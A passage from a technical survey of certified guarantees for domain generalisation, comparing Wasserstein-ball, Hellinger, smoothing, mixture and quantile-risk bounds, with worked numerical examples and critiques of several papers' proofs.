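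*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking the sensitivity from a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's outputs over a region of inputs. Suppose the verifier has shown that the input u to a ReLU lies between −1 and 3. The true output follows two line segments, from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and on to (3, 3). The verifier replaces them with the triangle that has these three corners. After doing this for every ReLU, it can bound the network's largest output by linear programming. The bound may be too high but never too low, because each triangle contains the true output. The amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, whereas exact methods may have to consider both segments of every ReLU whose input could be negative or positive, which gives up to 2ˢ cases for s such ReLUs.

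The verifier thus gives the range of an output over a region, and Gokavarapu and colleagues divide this range by the region's radius to get a sensitivity, S. This step is wrong because a function can be steep and still have a small range. For example, a function that zigzags between 0 and 0.01, changing direction every 0.001, has a slope of 10, but its range divided by the radius is only 0.01 over a region of radius 1. ReLU networks can produce such zigzags, so the calculated S may be much too small. Gokavarapu and colleagues also mention slope bounds computed layer by layer, which do not have this fault.

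Their main theorem has a gap as well. They assume that the distribution of pictures changes while the probability of each label for a given picture stays the same, and they measure the distance between the pictures alone. A classifier that answers "dog" for every picture has zero sensitivity, so the theorem implies that its loss is the same on every domain. But if the source pictures are all dogs and the new ones are all horses, its error rate rises from 0 to 100%. The bound does hold under Mehra and colleagues' rule for labels.

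In a worked example, Gokavarapu and colleagues classify numbers by the sign of wx + b under the hinge loss, for which S = |w|. They sort the source values and an unlabelled sample from the new domain, pair them in order, and take the average distance between pairs as W₁. With w = 3 and W₁ = 0.1, the hinge loss can rise by at most 0.3, provided paired values have the same label. The method gives no bound on the error rate, because the error on a single example jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary and so has no finite sensitivity.

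### Bounds from the growth of the loss

A sensitivity bound assumes that the loss can keep rising at its steepest rate however far the input moves. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) instead uses the whole growth curve, which gives the largest rise in a source picture's loss that a move of up to each distance can cause. Its bounds do not require the loss to be continuous, so they apply to error rates.

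The upper bound comes from plotting the largest growth over all source pictures at each distance against squared distance. The least concave majorant of this graph is the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below it. The curve's height at ρ² is an upper bound on how much the average loss can rise within the ball. This is because, in any transport plan within the budget, the rise for each piece of mass is at most the curve's height at the squared distance that the piece moves. Because the curve is concave, the average of these heights is at most its height at the average squared distance, which is at most ρ².

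In the lower bound, each source picture has its own budget of ρ². An attacker can move a fraction ρ²/t² of the picture's mass by a distance t, for any t of at least ρ, and gains that fraction of the growth at t. Averaging the best such gain over the source pictures gives a rise that some distribution in the ball achieves. In Chu's terms, the best gain is the least star-shaped majorant of the growth curve, where being star-shaped is a weaker condition than being concave.

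The five points from the previous section, with squared distances to the nearest error of 1, 1, 4, 4 and 9, show how far apart the two bounds can be. At ρ² = 1, the exact worst-case error is 0.55. The lower bound is 0.52, the average of the gains 1, 1, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/9. The upper bound is an error rate of 100%, because the largest growth jumps from 0 to 1 at a squared distance of 1, so the string reaches a height of 1 there. At ρ² = 0.4, the string's height equals the exact worst-case error of 0.4, while the lower bound is 0.21. The upper bound is loose at the larger radius because it treats every source point as if it were as close to an error as the closest one.

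Computing growth curves exactly is usually intractable for a deep network. Chu replaces them with an "adversarial score", a concave curve that limits how far a layer's output can move when its input moves a given distance. Feeding the limit for one layer into the curve for the next gives a score for the whole network. The score is lower than the sensitivity bound for activations that level off. For example, the output of a single tanh unit can never change by more than 2. For an input change of 4, its score is 1.93, while its sensitivity of 1 gives a limit of 4. Attention and layer normalisation, both common in modern language and vision models, also have scores below their sensitivity bounds. For linear layers, ReLU and cross-entropy, however, the score equals the sensitivity bound, so Chu's method offers no improvement for a standard ReLU classifier such as ResNet-50.

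Chu compared the score with a sensitivity bound and with a gradient estimate, which adds ρ times an average gradient size to the source loss, as in the work of Bai and colleagues. A network with two layers of 16 tanh units predicted travel times to the centre of Madrid from the map coordinates of 1,000 locations. The score was always below the sensitivity bound and varied less during training than the gradient estimate. The gradient estimate isn't a certificate, because it is accurate only as the radius approaches zero and can be above or below the true worst case. The experiment used two input numbers and radii of up to 0.001, a much simpler setting than classifying photographs.

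### Bounds from observed losses alone

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, need no information about the network's interior. They use the mean and variance of its losses on source data, together with the largest possible loss. In place of the Wasserstein distance, they use the Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same points:

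H(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ (√p − √q)² )

The sum becomes an integral for continuous distributions. H is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when their supports do not overlap.

Let m and v be the mean and variance of the loss on the source distribution, and let M be its largest possible value. For every distribution within Hellinger distance h of the source, Weber and colleagues prove that the average loss is at most

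m + 2(1 − h²)√(kv) + k( M − m − v/(M − m) ), where k = 1 − (1 − h²)²

The formula applies only up to a certain radius, which depends on m, v and M. Because M must be finite, it does not cover ordinary cross-entropy. For an error rate e, M = 1 and v = e(1 − e), and the bound becomes

e + 2(1 − h²)√(k e(1 − e)) + k(1 − 2e)

The table shows the result for a classifier with a source error of 10%.

| Hellinger distance from the source | Bound on the error rate |
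|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 20.0% |
| 0.2 | 32.4% |
| 0.5 | 74.8% |
| 0.83 | 100% |

Weber and colleagues derive the general formula from inner products between functions. For error rates there is a short geometric argument. The square roots of the probabilities that a distribution gives to each labelled picture form a vector of length 1, because their squares add up to one. If the error rate is e, the part of the vector on the misclassified pictures has length √e, so the vector makes an angle a with the space of error-free distributions, where sin² a = e. The vectors of two distributions at Hellinger distance h meet at an angle b, where cos b = 1 − h². The vector of a new distribution at distance h therefore makes an angle of at most a + b with the error-free space, and the new error rate is at most sin²(a + b) as long as a + b does not exceed 90°. With e = 0.1 and h = 0.1, the angles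 are 18.4° and 8.1°, and the new error rate is at most 0.20.

By the same argument, the worst distribution contains the same pictures as the source, but the misclassified ones have a total weight of 20% instead of 10%. A Hellinger certificate therefore protects mainly against changes in how often kinds of pictures already in the source appear.

The method's main advantage is scale. Its formula uses only the network's losses, so the size of the network does not affect the computation. Weber and colleagues certified EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and report the first non-trivial certificates of this kind for a problem that large. They also certified a DenseNet on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and two language models on the text datasets Yelp and SNLI.

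Their certificates are meant to hold with 99% confidence, accounting for the error in estimating m and v from a sample. The allowance for this error is far smaller than the sampling term of Sinha and colleagues, because the network is fixed before the sample is drawn and the bound need not cover every possible setting of its weights. However, the finite-sample formula as printed omits the allowance for error in the mean. At h = 0 it reduces to the claim that the true average loss is no higher than the sample average, which is false for about half of all samples. Restoring the missing allowance adds about 1.6 percentage points to a bound on the error rate with the 10,000 SNLI examples, and 3.6 points with the 2,000 from Yelp.

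Weber and colleagues also tested the certificates on 100,000 random changes to the class proportions of CIFAR-10 and Yelp. The bounds held, with a clear gap between them and the observed losses. Part of the gap is unavoidable because the bounds cover every kind of shift within a given Hellinger distance, not only changes in class proportions. Suppose two classes are equally common and the overall error rate is 10%, with all the errors in one class, whose error rate is therefore 20%. If that class's share rises to 80%, the overall error rate rises to 16%. The Hellinger distance for this change is 0.23, and the certificate at that distance is 36%.

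The certificate is much tighter in Weber and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits. In the training data, the digits 0 to 4 are green and 5 to 9 are red, and in the test data the colours are swapped. The network learns to rely on colour, so it is right on nearly all the training digits and wrong on nearly all the test digits. They mixed the two sets in varying proportions. If the source error is zero and 10% of a mixture has swapped colours, the Hellinger distance is 0.23 and the formula gives a bound of exactly 10%, equal to the share of digits with swapped colours.

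If the source and new domains do not overlap, the distance is 1 and the certificate gives no information. This is usual in domain generalisation, since no photograph is also a sketch. Even partial overlap may not be enough. If 10% of a new domain followed the source distribution and the rest had no counterpart there, the distance would be 0.83, and the bound for the classifier in the table would be 100%. One could instead measure the overlap between feature vectors, which is never smaller than the overlap between pictures. The bound would still hold because the loss depends on a picture only through its features. But Weber and colleagues describe estimating Hellinger distances from data as largely an open problem.

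They also compared their bound with two Wasserstein bounds, one from Sinha and colleagues and the other a sensitivity bound, on artificial data made of Gaussian clouds shifted by a fixed amount. Both Wasserstein bounds became looser as the networks grew, while the Hellinger bound hardly changed. The setting suits the Hellinger distance because Gaussian clouds always overlap. Shifting a single Gaussian by one standard deviation gives a distance of 0.34, and shifting it by four gives 0.93. The comparison therefore does not show that the Hellinger bound would be tighter for real domains.

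### Smoothing against known transformations

In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022) reject divergences such as the Hellinger distance because they depend on overlap between the distributions. Their method keeps the Wasserstein distance but works for any network, including one with ReLU activations. It randomly transforms each image before classifying it, and the guarantee applies to this randomised classifier, not the original network.

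The method requires a family of transformations with numerical parameters, in which applying θ and then θ′ has the same effect as applying θ + θ′ once. One example multiplies the red, green and blue values of a picture by 2 to the powers θ_R, θ_G and θ_B and then rescales the result. The distance between two pictures is the size of the smallest θ that turns one into the other, so a picture and its copy with red doubled relative to the other colours are at most 1 apart. The distance is infinite if no transformation in the family turns one picture into the other.

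Suppose the random parameters come from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If two pictures are a distance d apart, their randomly transformed versions come from two overlapping Gaussians whose centres are d apart. The network's chance of being right can differ between the two pictures only to the extent that the Gaussians do not overlap, which is at most

ψ(d) = erf( d / (2√2 σ) )

where erf is the error function of statistics. Now take the cheapest plan from the source distribution to the new one, and let its average distance be ε. The change in accuracy is at most the average of ψ(d) over the plan. Because ψ is concave, this average is at most ψ(ε), by the same step that Chu uses for the concave majorant. The resulting losses of accuracy are easy to tabulate.

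| Average shift | Largest possible fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| σ/4 | 9.9 |
| σ/2 | 19.7 |
| σ | 38.3 |
| 2σ | 68.3 |

A randomised classifier with 90% accuracy on the source therefore keeps at least 70.3% under any shift with an average size of σ/2. A larger σ slows the guarantee's decline but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Rotation angles add up in the same way, apart from small errors from the pixel grid, so the theorem could in principle cover Rotated MNIST. Limiting the fall to 19.7 points for a 30° rotation would require σ = 60°. That much noise rotates about 13% of digits by more than 90°, which makes a 6 hard to tell from a 9.

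Kumar and colleagues applied the method to CIFAR-10 with shifts in colour, in hue, and in brightness and saturation. They compared the certified accuracy with the measured accuracy of networks without smoothing under random shifts of the same kinds. The certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of an ordinary network. For small shifts it was reasonably close to that of a network trained on randomly transformed pictures, and for hue the two were nearly equal. The method needs little computation because certifying a whole distribution takes only one random draw per picture.

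Adding a fixed pattern to the pixel values also satisfies the conditions, so the theorem gives a guarantee over a ball in pixel space without the smoothness that Sinha and colleagues need. But large shifts require too much noise. If the images shift by an average of 5 units, limiting the fall in accuracy to 19.7 points requires noise with a standard deviation of 10 in every pixel. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, that much noise would completely hide the digit.

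The certificate is most useful when one knows what will change. A new hospital might fit the assumption if its slides differ from earlier ones only in stain colour, its patients are similar, and the colour transformation describes the stain well. A change from photographs to sketches does not fit. No recolouring turns one into the other, so the distance is infinite.

Artistic style can be randomised even though it has no simple parameters that add up. In *On the Fly Neural Style Smoothing for Risk-Averse Domain Generalization* (2023), Mehra and colleagues use a style-transfer network to redraw a test image in many random styles. They return the class that the original classifier predicts most often, and abstain if the predictions disagree too much. In *Certifiable Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), Ye, Zhu and colleagues also work one input at a time, using random distributions and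 large margins to certify predictions in a semantic space instead of in pixels. Both methods help to decide which individual predictions to trust, but they don't replace an upper bound on the average loss over a whole domain.

The table compares what each method requires, with Cert-DG included for reference.

| Method | What one must know about the model | What one must know about the shift |
|---|---|---|
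| Cert-DG | Its feature vectors and linear head | Its size in representation space |
| Sinha and colleagues | The whole network, which must be smooth | Its size in pixel space, which must be small |
| Gokavarapu and colleagues | An upper limit on its sensitivity | The average distance moved, with labels unchanged |
| Chu | The growth of its loss, or a score for each layer | Its Wasserstein size |
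| Weber and colleagues | The mean, variance and maximum of its losses | Its Hellinger size, which requires overlap with the source |
| Kumar and colleagues | Its accuracy on randomly transformed source pictures | The type of transformation and its average size |
| Style smoothing | Its predictions on restyled copies of each test picture | That the domains differ mainly in style |

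## Guarantees that rest on how domains arise

The source data do not show how large the radius of a Wasserstein ball should be. Other work starts from an assumption about how domains arise, so that the source domains provide evidence about unseen ones.

### Why a ball may be the wrong set

Any guarantee for an unseen domain requires some assumption about how it relates to the observed ones. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) ask in *Rural Readiness* when diagnostic tools trained on data from large hospitals will work for rural populations with little data. If all the observed populations are identical and a new one differs markedly from them, the data give little reason to expect the tools to work there. A guarantee over a ball also rests on an assumption, namely that the new domain lies within distance ρ of the sources.

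This assumption ignores how the sources differ from one another. Suppose a tumour classifier is trained on slides from ten hospitals that differ only in stain colour. This is good evidence that an eleventh hospital will also differ mainly in colour. Cert-DG pools the ten hospitals into one distribution and lets feature vectors move equally far in every direction, so the worst case moves them straight towards the decision boundary. A stain is unlikely to push every cell's features towards the wrong class. The ball can therefore contain many distributions that no hospital would produce, and it can leave out a hospital whose stain moves the features a long way in a harmless direction.

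Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, object to worst-case goals more generally. They argue that training for the worst domain tends to produce overly conservative models, which sacrifice accuracy to guard against unlikely outcomes.

### Domains drawn at random

One can treat the source domains and the new domain as independent draws from a single distribution over domains. Garg, Kalai and colleagues, in *Learn to Expect the Unexpected*, call it a meta-distribution. The assumption is plausible for hospitals or wildlife cameras, where a population of similar sites exists. For a model f and an error threshold τ, the quantity of interest is the share of domains on which the model fails:

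p = Pr( error of f on a random domain > τ )

Suppose someone fixes a model, then collects labelled data from k new domains, and the model passes on all of them. If the failing share is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Values of p that make this probability less than 5% are implausible, so with 95% confidence

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

For k = 3 the bound is 63%, and for k = 30 it is 9.5%. The table also gives the corresponding bounds for a model that fails on one of the domains.

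| Independent domains tested | Bound on the failing share if all pass | Bound if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 domains without a failure. More pictures from the same three domains do not help, because they only make the measured errors on those three more precise. *Quantile Risk Control* applies similar reasoning to single predictions, using the sorted losses to bound a high quantile of the loss.

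The calculation does not hold for a model trained on the same k domains, because the model may have learned something peculiar to each of them, and its success there would then show little about other domains. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives a bound for this case that depends on the domain shattering dimension D of a class of classifiers. D is the largest number of domains for which, however one divides them into two groups, some classifier in the class has error clearly below τ on every domain in one group and above τ on every domain in the other. If D is large, a classifier in the class can fit many source domains without doing well on others.

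Suppose some classifier in the class has error comfortably below τ on every domain. If the learner picks the classifier with the lowest error on its worst source domain, then with probability at least 1 − δ its failing share is at most of order

( D ln² k + ln(1/δ) ) / k

Dwork, Hu and Shao also prove a nearly matching lower bound. On a slightly enlarged family of domains, no method can guarantee a failing share below the order of (D + ln(1/δ))/k, even if it knows every source distribution exactly.

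Ordinary training on the pooled data can fail in this setting. Suppose one classifier has 30% error on every domain, and another has 0% error on half the domains and 50% on the rest. The second has the lower average error, 25%, so pooled training selects it. With an error threshold of 30%, the second classifier fails on half the domains, while the first fails on none.

The bound is weak for benchmarks of the usual size. Even if D and the constant hidden in the order were both 1, three domains at 95% confidence would give a bound of (1.2 + 3.0)/3 = 1.4, which is uninformative because a share cannot exceed 1. Thirty domains would give 0.49. D may be far higher for large networks. D is at most of the order of the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different labellings a class can produce, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. With enough domains, it is better to keep some out of training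 and apply the simpler formula to them.

### Mixtures of the sources

A more restrictive assumption is that every new domain is a mixture of the source domains P₁, …, P_k, with unknown weights λᵢ that are non-negative and add up to one. The average loss is linear in the weights. If Rᵢ is the loss on source i, then

loss on the mixture = Σ λᵢRᵢ ≤ max Rᵢ

The worst mixture is therefore the source with the highest loss. Only the k source losses need to be estimated, and the bound is exact because the worst source is one of the allowed mixtures. As Robey and colleagues note, the assumption makes domain generalisation a case of distributionally robust optimisation, with the set of mixtures in place of a ball. Dwork, Hu and Shao cite a 2019 paper by Mohri and colleagues that uses the assumption with a restricted range of mixture weights.

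Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, studies the case of two sources, calm and crisis periods. If the share of crisis data is π in training and π′ after deployment, the loss changes by

(π′ − π)(R_crisis − R_calm)

Suppose a model has an error of 5% in calm periods and 20% in crises. With 10% crisis data the overall error is 6.5%, and with 40% it rises to 11%. The worst-source bound is 20% for any mix of the two, so it can be calculated without forecasting the crisis share. On 25 years of share indices, Poudel found that a penalty computed from the actual crisis share tracked the observed change in loss well, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Estimates made before deployment were unreliable because they required a forecast of the next crisis.

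Neither the set of mixtures nor a Wasserstein ball contains the other. Suppose the sources are the photos and sketches in PACS. Because houses are much rarer among the sketches, the sketches alone are infinitely far from the pooled sources under Mehra and colleagues' rule for labels, yet they are one of the mixtures. No mixture of photos and sketches contains a cartoon. The mixture assumption suits cases where familiar kinds of data will appear in new proportions, but it excludes most of what benchmarks count as an unseen domain.

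### A known model of variation

In the transformation model of Robey and colleagues, there is an underlying random picture X with label Y, and a function G turns it into the picture G(X, e) seen in domain e. For cell images, X might be the cells themselves and e the staining and lighting at one hospital. The probability of each label must not depend on e, so a tumour remains a tumour whatever the stain. The worst-case problem is then to choose f to minimise

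max over e of E ℓ( f(G(X, e)), Y )

A classifier f is G-invariant if f(G(x, e)) = f(x) for every domain e and almost every x. For such a classifier, the expression inside the maximum is E ℓ(f(X), Y), which does not depend on e, so the expected loss is the same on every domain. This holds however far apart the domains are in pixels or features.

Exact invariance is hard to achieve, but the argument still works if violations are small. If changing x to G(x, e) alters the prediction for at most 3% of pictures in every domain, the error rate on any domain is at most 3 percentage points above the error on the underlying pictures. Robey and colleagues relax the constraint in a similar way, requiring the average difference between predictions to stay below a margin. They prove that the best value of the problem their algorithm solves is close to that of the exact problem. The gap consists of a term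 proportional to the margin, a term for the network's limited flexibility, and a sampling term of order √(ln N/N) for N pictures.

This theorem concerns the best achievable loss, so it does not certify a particular trained network. It also has no term for the number of source domains, although the algorithm enforces invariance only on those domains. If all the sources were identical, the constraint would have no effect, and the computed optimum could be far too low. The result can therefore hold only when the sources represent the whole family.

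The function G is also unknown in most applications, and Robey and colleagues concede that one cannot in general learn the true G from source domains alone. They approximate it with MUNIT, a network that translates images from one style into many others, and then train a classifier whose predictions change little under these translations. On microscope slides from an unseen hospital, accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 73.3% for ordinary training. On PACS, it rose from 74.8% to 85.2% for sketches but fell from 83.2% to 80.6% for art paintings. The gain was largest on the slides, where the assumption about how domains arise is most natural. These are test scores, and a guarantee for the next hospital would require that the learned G can reproduce that hospital's slides.

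### A high quantile of the loss

Eastwood and colleagues keep the distribution over domains but give up the worst case. Each model has a distribution of losses, one for each domain that might be drawn. Its α-quantile is the smallest t such that

Pr( loss on a random domain ≤ t ) ≥ α

Robey (2025) explains in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that this value is an upper bound on the loss in a new domain that holds with probability α. Setting α = 1 gives the worst case again, apart from domains of probability zero, while α = 0.5 gives the median. A hospital group could choose α = 0.95 and accept that the bound will fail at one site in twenty.

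The method, Empirical Quantile Risk Minimization (EQRM), fits a smooth distribution to the losses on the source domains and trains the network to lower its α-quantile. The distribution extends beyond the largest observed loss, so the method allows for new domains that are harder than any source. Suppose one model has source losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and another has 0.5 on all three. The first has the lower mean, but with a Gaussian fit its 99% quantile is 0.4 + 2.33 × 0.2 = 0.87, compared with 0.5 for the second, so a high α favours the second.

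In this example, nearly all the information about the tail comes from assuming a Gaussian shape. Without that assumption, the largest of three independent losses bounds only the 37% quantile with 95% confidence, by the calculation that gave 63% above. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the number of domains and the number of pictures per domain both grow. They acknowledge that a tight bound needs many domains and that α has a less precise meaning when there are few.

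As α approaches 1, the objective penalises differences between the losses on the source domains more heavily, so training evens them out, much as V-REx does. Eastwood and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in which one variable causes the outcome and another results from it. The second predicts the outcome better on average, but its reliability varies between domains. A model trained with a moderate α uses both variables, while one trained with α near 1 relies almost entirely on the cause.

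The method was tested on iWildCam, a dataset of photographs of 182 animal species in which each camera is a domain, with 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing. GroupDRO, included for comparison, minimises the loss on the worst source domain, which is the right aim if new domains are mixtures of the source domains.

| Training method | Mean loss over test cameras | Median | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
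|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| GroupDRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| EQRM, α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Assigning equal probability to all 182 species would give a loss of 5.20, so ordinary training does no better than uniform guessing on its worst camera. EQRM considerably reduces the highest losses. It also improves the mean, which is more surprising. One explanation Eastwood and colleagues offer is that the test cameras may not be random draws from the same population as the training cameras. In that case the guarantee would not apply, because it assumes that they are. If the cameras were independent draws, then for any model fixed before the test, we could say with 95% confidence that the loss on at least 94% of all cameras is no greater than the largest loss among the 48.

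### Theory from 2026

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu make no assumption about sampling and let an adversary choose both the sources and the new domain. This rules out any useful fixed bound on the error, so they set a relative goal. A classifier is consistent if its error is at most b on each of the k sources. The learner must produce a single classifier whose error on any new domain is at most ε above that of the worst consistent classifier on that domain. The guarantee is strong if all consistent classifiers do well on the new domain, but it doesn't limit the error if one of them fails completely.

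Suppose some classifier in the class has error at most a on every source, with a below b, and let V be the VC dimension of the class. In the worst case, the number of labelled source examples needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

b/(b − a)² × k × (V + ln(1/δ))

The proof of the lower bound divides all classifiers but one into k groups. In the new domain, the ungrouped classifier is always right and every other one is wrong half the time. On source i, the classifiers in group i have an error just above b, and all others have error a. Data from source i can therefore rule out only the classifiers in group i, so the learner needs a lot of data from every source. Doing well on k known domains takes much less data, because the amount required grows with k + V instead of k × V.

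The sample requirement falls sharply if a consistent classifier may fail on a small share g of the sources, because the factor k becomes 1/g. With a = 0.05, b = 0.10 and 300 sources, the multiplier of V + ln(1/δ) drops from 12,000 to 400 when g is 10%. The guarantee is weaker, however, because more classifiers count as consistent and the worst of them may do worse on the new domain. A labelled sample from the new domain reduces the worst-case requirement only once it has about (V + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, which is enough to learn from that domain alone.

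The relaxed version also improves the earlier result for randomly drawn domains. If the error threshold and g are constants, the total number of labelled examples no longer needs to grow with the number of domains. But the learner still needs many domains, and the bound on the failing share increases by g.

*Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) bounds the average loss on new domains by the source loss plus a sampling term and a distance term. The sampling term is proportional to β, the most that the average source loss can change when one source's data are replaced. Stronger regularisation is meant to reduce β. The distance term is 2√2M times the average Jensen–Shannon distance between source and new domains, where M is the largest possible loss. Like the Hellinger distance, this distance measures overlap, and it equals √(ln 2) for domains with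 no picture in common. The distance term is then 2.35M, more than twice the largest possible loss. Zheng accepts that this term cannot be reduced without data from the new domain.

The sampling term is also too small, because the proof rescales the deviation without rescaling β. For a fixed classifier that is right half the time on each of ten domains, with N pictures from each, β is 0.1. By Zheng's formula, the sampled error should fall more than 0.039/√N below the true error in at most 5% of samples. But the standard deviation of the sampled error is 0.158/√N, so it falls that far below in about 40% of samples.

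Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, treat each domain as a point in a Wasserstein space over feature vectors. They bound the gap between the average loss on new domains and the average loss on the source samples. Two terms measure how well the class of models can fit random noise, one across domains and one across the pictures within them. A third allows for the limited number of pictures per domain. The fourth allows for having only k domains and is of order

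√( (C − 1) ln(1/δ) / (kK) )

Here K is a lower limit on the curvature of the feature space, and C measures how far any single domain differs from the average of all domains. If ten equally common domains do not overlap, C is 10. The number of sources needed to keep this term small therefore grows with the variety of domains. The bound requires C to be finite, so every domain must overlap with the average one. It also limits only an average over domains, so results on a few domains may still be very bad.

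Wang and colleagues varied the curvature by placing feature vectors on spheres of different radii. Smaller spheres, which have higher curvature, usually gave a smaller gap between target and training error on PACS, except when photos were the target. More source domains usually reduced the gap too. A smaller gap can come from a higher training error, so it doesn't necessarily mean the model is better.

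### What a ball offers in return

A ball certificate does not assume that domains are sampled at random from a population. If valid, it holds even when an adversary chooses the new domain from within the ball. This matters for PACS because its four domains are styles that researchers picked, and it is hard to name a population from which they would be independent draws.

The small number of domains is an even greater difficulty. Eastwood and colleagues point out that the standard benchmarks they used, including PACS and VLCS, have only four or six domains each, too few to compare high quantiles meaningfully. A model that passes on three out of three domains could still fail on 63% of the others. Cert-DG needs only one or two source domains, but the user still has to assume a radius.

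The advantage disappears when there are many labelled domains. Suppose someone measures how far 30 independent held-out domains are from the sources and certifies the model at the largest distance. With 95% confidence, the certified loss is then an upper bound on the loss in at least 90.5% of all domains. But the largest loss measured on the 30 domains bounds the same share with the same confidence, and it is never higher than a valid certified loss at that radius. The ball is therefore most useful when there are too few domains to learn how domains vary.

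## Whether the computed figure is a true upper bound

Every value of γ gives a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss, provided the robust surrogate φ_γ is not underestimated. Cert-DG estimates the surrogate by gradient ascent on a sample of about 1,000 source images. The computed figure can be too low if the ascent stops at a local maximum, or if the sample is easier than the domains it came from. Even without these errors, the figure may be far above the loss on any real domain.

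### Whether gradient ascent finds the highest point

As in pixel space, gradient ascent is sure to find the maximum if the loss minus the penalty is concave. Mehra and colleagues describe the search over z as strongly concave for the hinge loss and, under a condition, for cross-entropy. For cross-entropy this is right only when γ is large enough, because cross-entropy with a linear head is convex in z and the penalty has to curve more strongly than the loss does.

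How large γ must be depends on how fast the softmax probabilities can change. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that they change by at most half as much as the class scores do. The head's weight matrix W enters twice, once in turning z into scores and once in turning the gradient for the scores into a gradient for z. The second derivative of the loss in any direction is therefore at most ‖W‖²/2, where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. The penalty's second derivative is 2γ, so loss minus penalty is concave whenever

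γ ≥ ‖W‖²/4

Many earlier analyses used a softmax constant of 1 instead of 1/2, which would double this threshold.

The condition on γ holds only when the attacker's best move is small. The gradient of the loss has length at most √2‖W‖, and at a peak it equals 2γ times the distance moved. If γ meets the condition, the best move is therefore at most 2√2/‖W‖ long, and it changes the correct class's lead over any other class by at most 4. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 99% has a lead of at least 4.6. For pictures classified that confidently, the guarantee applies only when the penalty on movement is large enough to keep an attacker from causing an error.

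For the hinge loss, the concavity claim fails at every γ, because the slope of the loss jumps upwards where the correct class's lead falls to 1 and a smooth penalty cannot cancel that jump. The modified hinge loss gives the ascent a direction to follow, but the ascent can still stop at a local maximum below the global one. Suppose γ = 1, α = 0.1, the correct class leads by 1.1, and moving one unit towards the only other class reduces the lead by 1. Small gradient steps stop at a lead of 1.05, where loss minus penalty is −0.0075. Moving by 0.5 instead reduces the lead to 0.6, where the loss is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.25, so the true surrogate is at least 0.15.

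When the ascent stops early, the reported figure can be a lower bound on the worst-case loss instead of an upper bound. Let m be the mean squared distance that the vectors have moved. Cert-DG reports their average loss plus γ(ρ² − m), and its updates to γ move m towards ρ². Once m equals ρ², the extra term is zero and the figure is the average loss of the moved vectors. Those vectors form a distribution inside the ball, so their average loss cannot exceed the worst case. The two are certain to be equal only if the ascent has found the highest point for every vector.

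Suppose there are two classes whose weight vectors are 1 apart, every source vector has a lead of 6 and so lies 6 units from the boundary, and ρ = 0.5. Cert-DG can settle with every vector moved 0.5 towards the boundary, which gives an average loss of 0.0041. Moving only one vector in 576, by 12 units, gives a higher average loss of 0.0129, and the mean squared distance is 144/576 = 0.25, exactly the budget. The ascent misses this distribution because, for a vector that starts far from the boundary, the penalty at first grows faster than the loss. Loss minus penalty is concave for γ of at least 1/8, but a γ that large is the best choice only for ρ up to about 0.01.

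### An upper bound without a search

The linear head allows a formula that limits the cross-entropy surrogate from both sides. Mehra and colleagues do not give it, but the derivation is short. Let f_j be the score of class j and y the correct class. For each of the K classes, including y, define

a_j = f_j(z₀) − f_y(z₀) + ‖w_j − w_y‖²/(4γ)

and let M be the largest of these values. For the correct class a_y = 0, so M is never negative.

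1. Cross-entropy equals ln Σ exp(f_j − f_y), with one term for each class. It is at least the largest score gap f_j − f_y, and at most that gap plus ln K.
2. Each score gap is a linear function of z. An attacker who cares about one gap alone does best by moving (w_j − w_y)/(2γ), and the gap minus the payment is then a_j.
3. The surrogate is therefore at least M and at most M + ln K.

A sharper upper limit comes from moving the penalty inside the logarithm, where it reduces every exponent by the same amount. If each class could then choose its own best z, the sum could only grow, so

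φ_γ(z₀, y) ≤ ln Σ exp(a_j)

This limit never exceeds M + ln K, and it approaches the ordinary loss as γ grows. Averaging it over the source vectors and adding γρ² gives a true upper bound on the worst-case loss around those vectors for any γ, so the search for the γ that makes the bound smallest can stop early without invalidating it. Using M in place of the limit and minimising over γ gives a lower bound, because M is the exact surrogate for a loss that never exceeds cross-entropy.

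For the example with a lead of 6 and a radius of 0.5, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Figure | Relation to the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Source loss plus ρ times the gradient size | 0.0037 | Too low |
| Ascent that moves every vector by 0.5 | 0.0041 | Too low |
| Formula with M | 0.0104 | Proven lower bound |
| Exact calculation | 0.0129 | Equal |
| Formula with ln Σ exp(a_j) | 0.049 | Proven upper bound |
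| Source loss plus ρ times the sensitivity | 0.50 | Proven upper bound |
| Formula with M + ln K | 0.70 | Proven upper bound |

The first row is the gradient estimate from Chu's comparison. The sharper formula gives about four times the exact value here, but is far tighter than the sensitivity bound.

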